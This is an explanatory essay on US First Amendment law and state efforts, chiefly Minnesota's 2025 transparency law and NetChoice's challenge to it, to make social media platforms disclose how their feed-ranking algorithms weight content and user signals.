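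The lenient rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but left out that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. Under the test that grew out of the case, a government may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and doesn't unduly burden the speaker. Much of the dispute over feed ranking is about whether explaining it is a factual disclosure, like a statement about court costs, or is closer to an editor's explanation of what belongs on the front page.

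Minnesota's law comes closest of any state's to requiring platforms to disclose their ranking weights. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to explain how they assess content quality and users' "expressed preferences", and how they weight these assessments against other signals. A tap on "not interested" is an expressed preference, so a platform using the formula in the earlier examples would have to explain how it weights that tap (−50) against a reply (10). The law doesn't specify whether the explanation must include numbers.

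A platform must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and report the results for content that people rated high or low in quality, content that did or didn't match their preferences, and content that broke the platform's rules. EU law doesn't require platforms to publish this much about the measured effects of ranking. *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, the legislature's 2026 amendment to the law, kept these duties and added one on age estimation from July 2027.

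NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect. It argues that a state cannot demand these algorithms, just as it could not force a newspaper "to reveal its editorial decision-making process" (quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*). It also argues that the phrase "the quality of content" is too vague for anyone to know what the law requires.

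On its page about the case, NetChoice (2025) also argues that the law is an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets without compensation and that the demand for worldwide data is excessive. The page records no ruling. Paul Taske, one of NetChoice's lawyers, told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025) that published algorithms could help bad actors. He also argued that the state was using disclosure to influence how platforms spread posts, which it may not regulate directly.

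Taske's strongest point is the last one, that an official who can demand an account of how a platform judges posts can use that power against a platform whose judgements he dislikes. In January 2021, days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, the attorney general of Texas demanded its internal records on content moderation. He used an ordinary investigative power, not a ranking law, so repealing Minnesota's law would not remove the danger. But a broad disclosure duty gives such an official more to use against a platform.

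Platforms can also point to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on content moderation. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it decides, by its own standards, which posts to include in a feed and how to order them. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. It declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave, without applying any independent content standards.

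A feed that ranks posts purely by predicted likes, replies and "not interested" taps looks like the kind the court declined to address. Real feeds mix this kind of calculation with something closer to editing. Facebook, for example, predicts what people will do but also pushes down posts it considers low in quality. NetChoice argues that the difference doesn't matter, and claims the same protection for an algorithm designed "to urge people to stay on and engage with the product".

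A federal appeals court went further in the platforms' favour in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large platforms to report to the attorney general how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about such content. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because a company that has to define "extremism" is taking a position on a disputed subject, not merely describing its product. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

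The decision threatens the part of Minnesota's ranking clause that makes platforms explain how they judge "quality" more than the part that makes them explain how much a "not interested" tap counts. In explaining how it judges quality, a platform may have to defend its view of what is misleading or hateful. It can disclose the weight of a tap without defending any view. A Colorado case supports the same distinction. *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a federal judge blocked a requirement to tell minors how social media affects their health. Those effects are a matter of scientific dispute, unlike the number by which a company multiplies a prediction when ranking posts.

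The states reply that social media is a product and that they may regulate what companies tell customers about it. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, responded to the lawsuit by saying that companies had tested addictive algorithms on residents "effectively in secret". In a separate case about warning labels, his office compares platforms to tobacco companies and defends the label as commercial speech in its *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026). The comparison suits health warnings better than disclosure of ranking weights, since the weight a feed gives to replies doesn't call for a warning, but the claim that a feed is a commercial service would apply to both.

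Republican and Democratic states have both supported regulating the feeds themselves. Texas, Utah and Oklahoma joined New York, Minnesota and others in the *Brief for States of New York, Arizona, Arkansas* (2026), which supports California's restrictions on "addictive feeds". In August 2026 a federal judge declined to block that law (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The law regulates personalised feeds but does not require anyone to explain them. Still, if courts treat such feeds as ordinary product design, platforms will find it much harder to compare them to a newspaper.

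The comparison is weaker than NetChoice suggests. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let Herbert, who was suing a television programme for libel, question its makers about their editorial decisions. So American law can force editors to explain themselves when someone has a good enough reason. But Herbert had a specific complaint against people he accused of harming him, while Minnesota wants a standing public account from every platform.

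TechNet, another industry group, told Minnesota legislators that having to disclose why a platform promoted a particular piece of content would be impractical and would violate the First Amendment. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument about burden in 2022, when it found that Florida probably could not require platforms to give a thorough rationale for each moderation decision, because platforms make so many of these decisions. The court was willing to let Florida require more general disclosures, such as a platform's standards.

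The burden of explaining feed rankings depends on how the law is written. If a platform has 100 million daily users and each sees 200 posts, explaining every post would take 20 billion notices a day. If the platform had to explain only the posts that users ask about, and they asked about one in 10,000, it would need two million a day. Software could write these from saved ranking scores. A court might still find that requirement excessive, and no state has tried one like it.

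The First Amendment limits only what governments can demand, so it does not stop platforms from telling users that the ranking system predicted they would reply to a post. Platforms could add this to the "Why am I seeing this?" notices they already write, which no American law requires.
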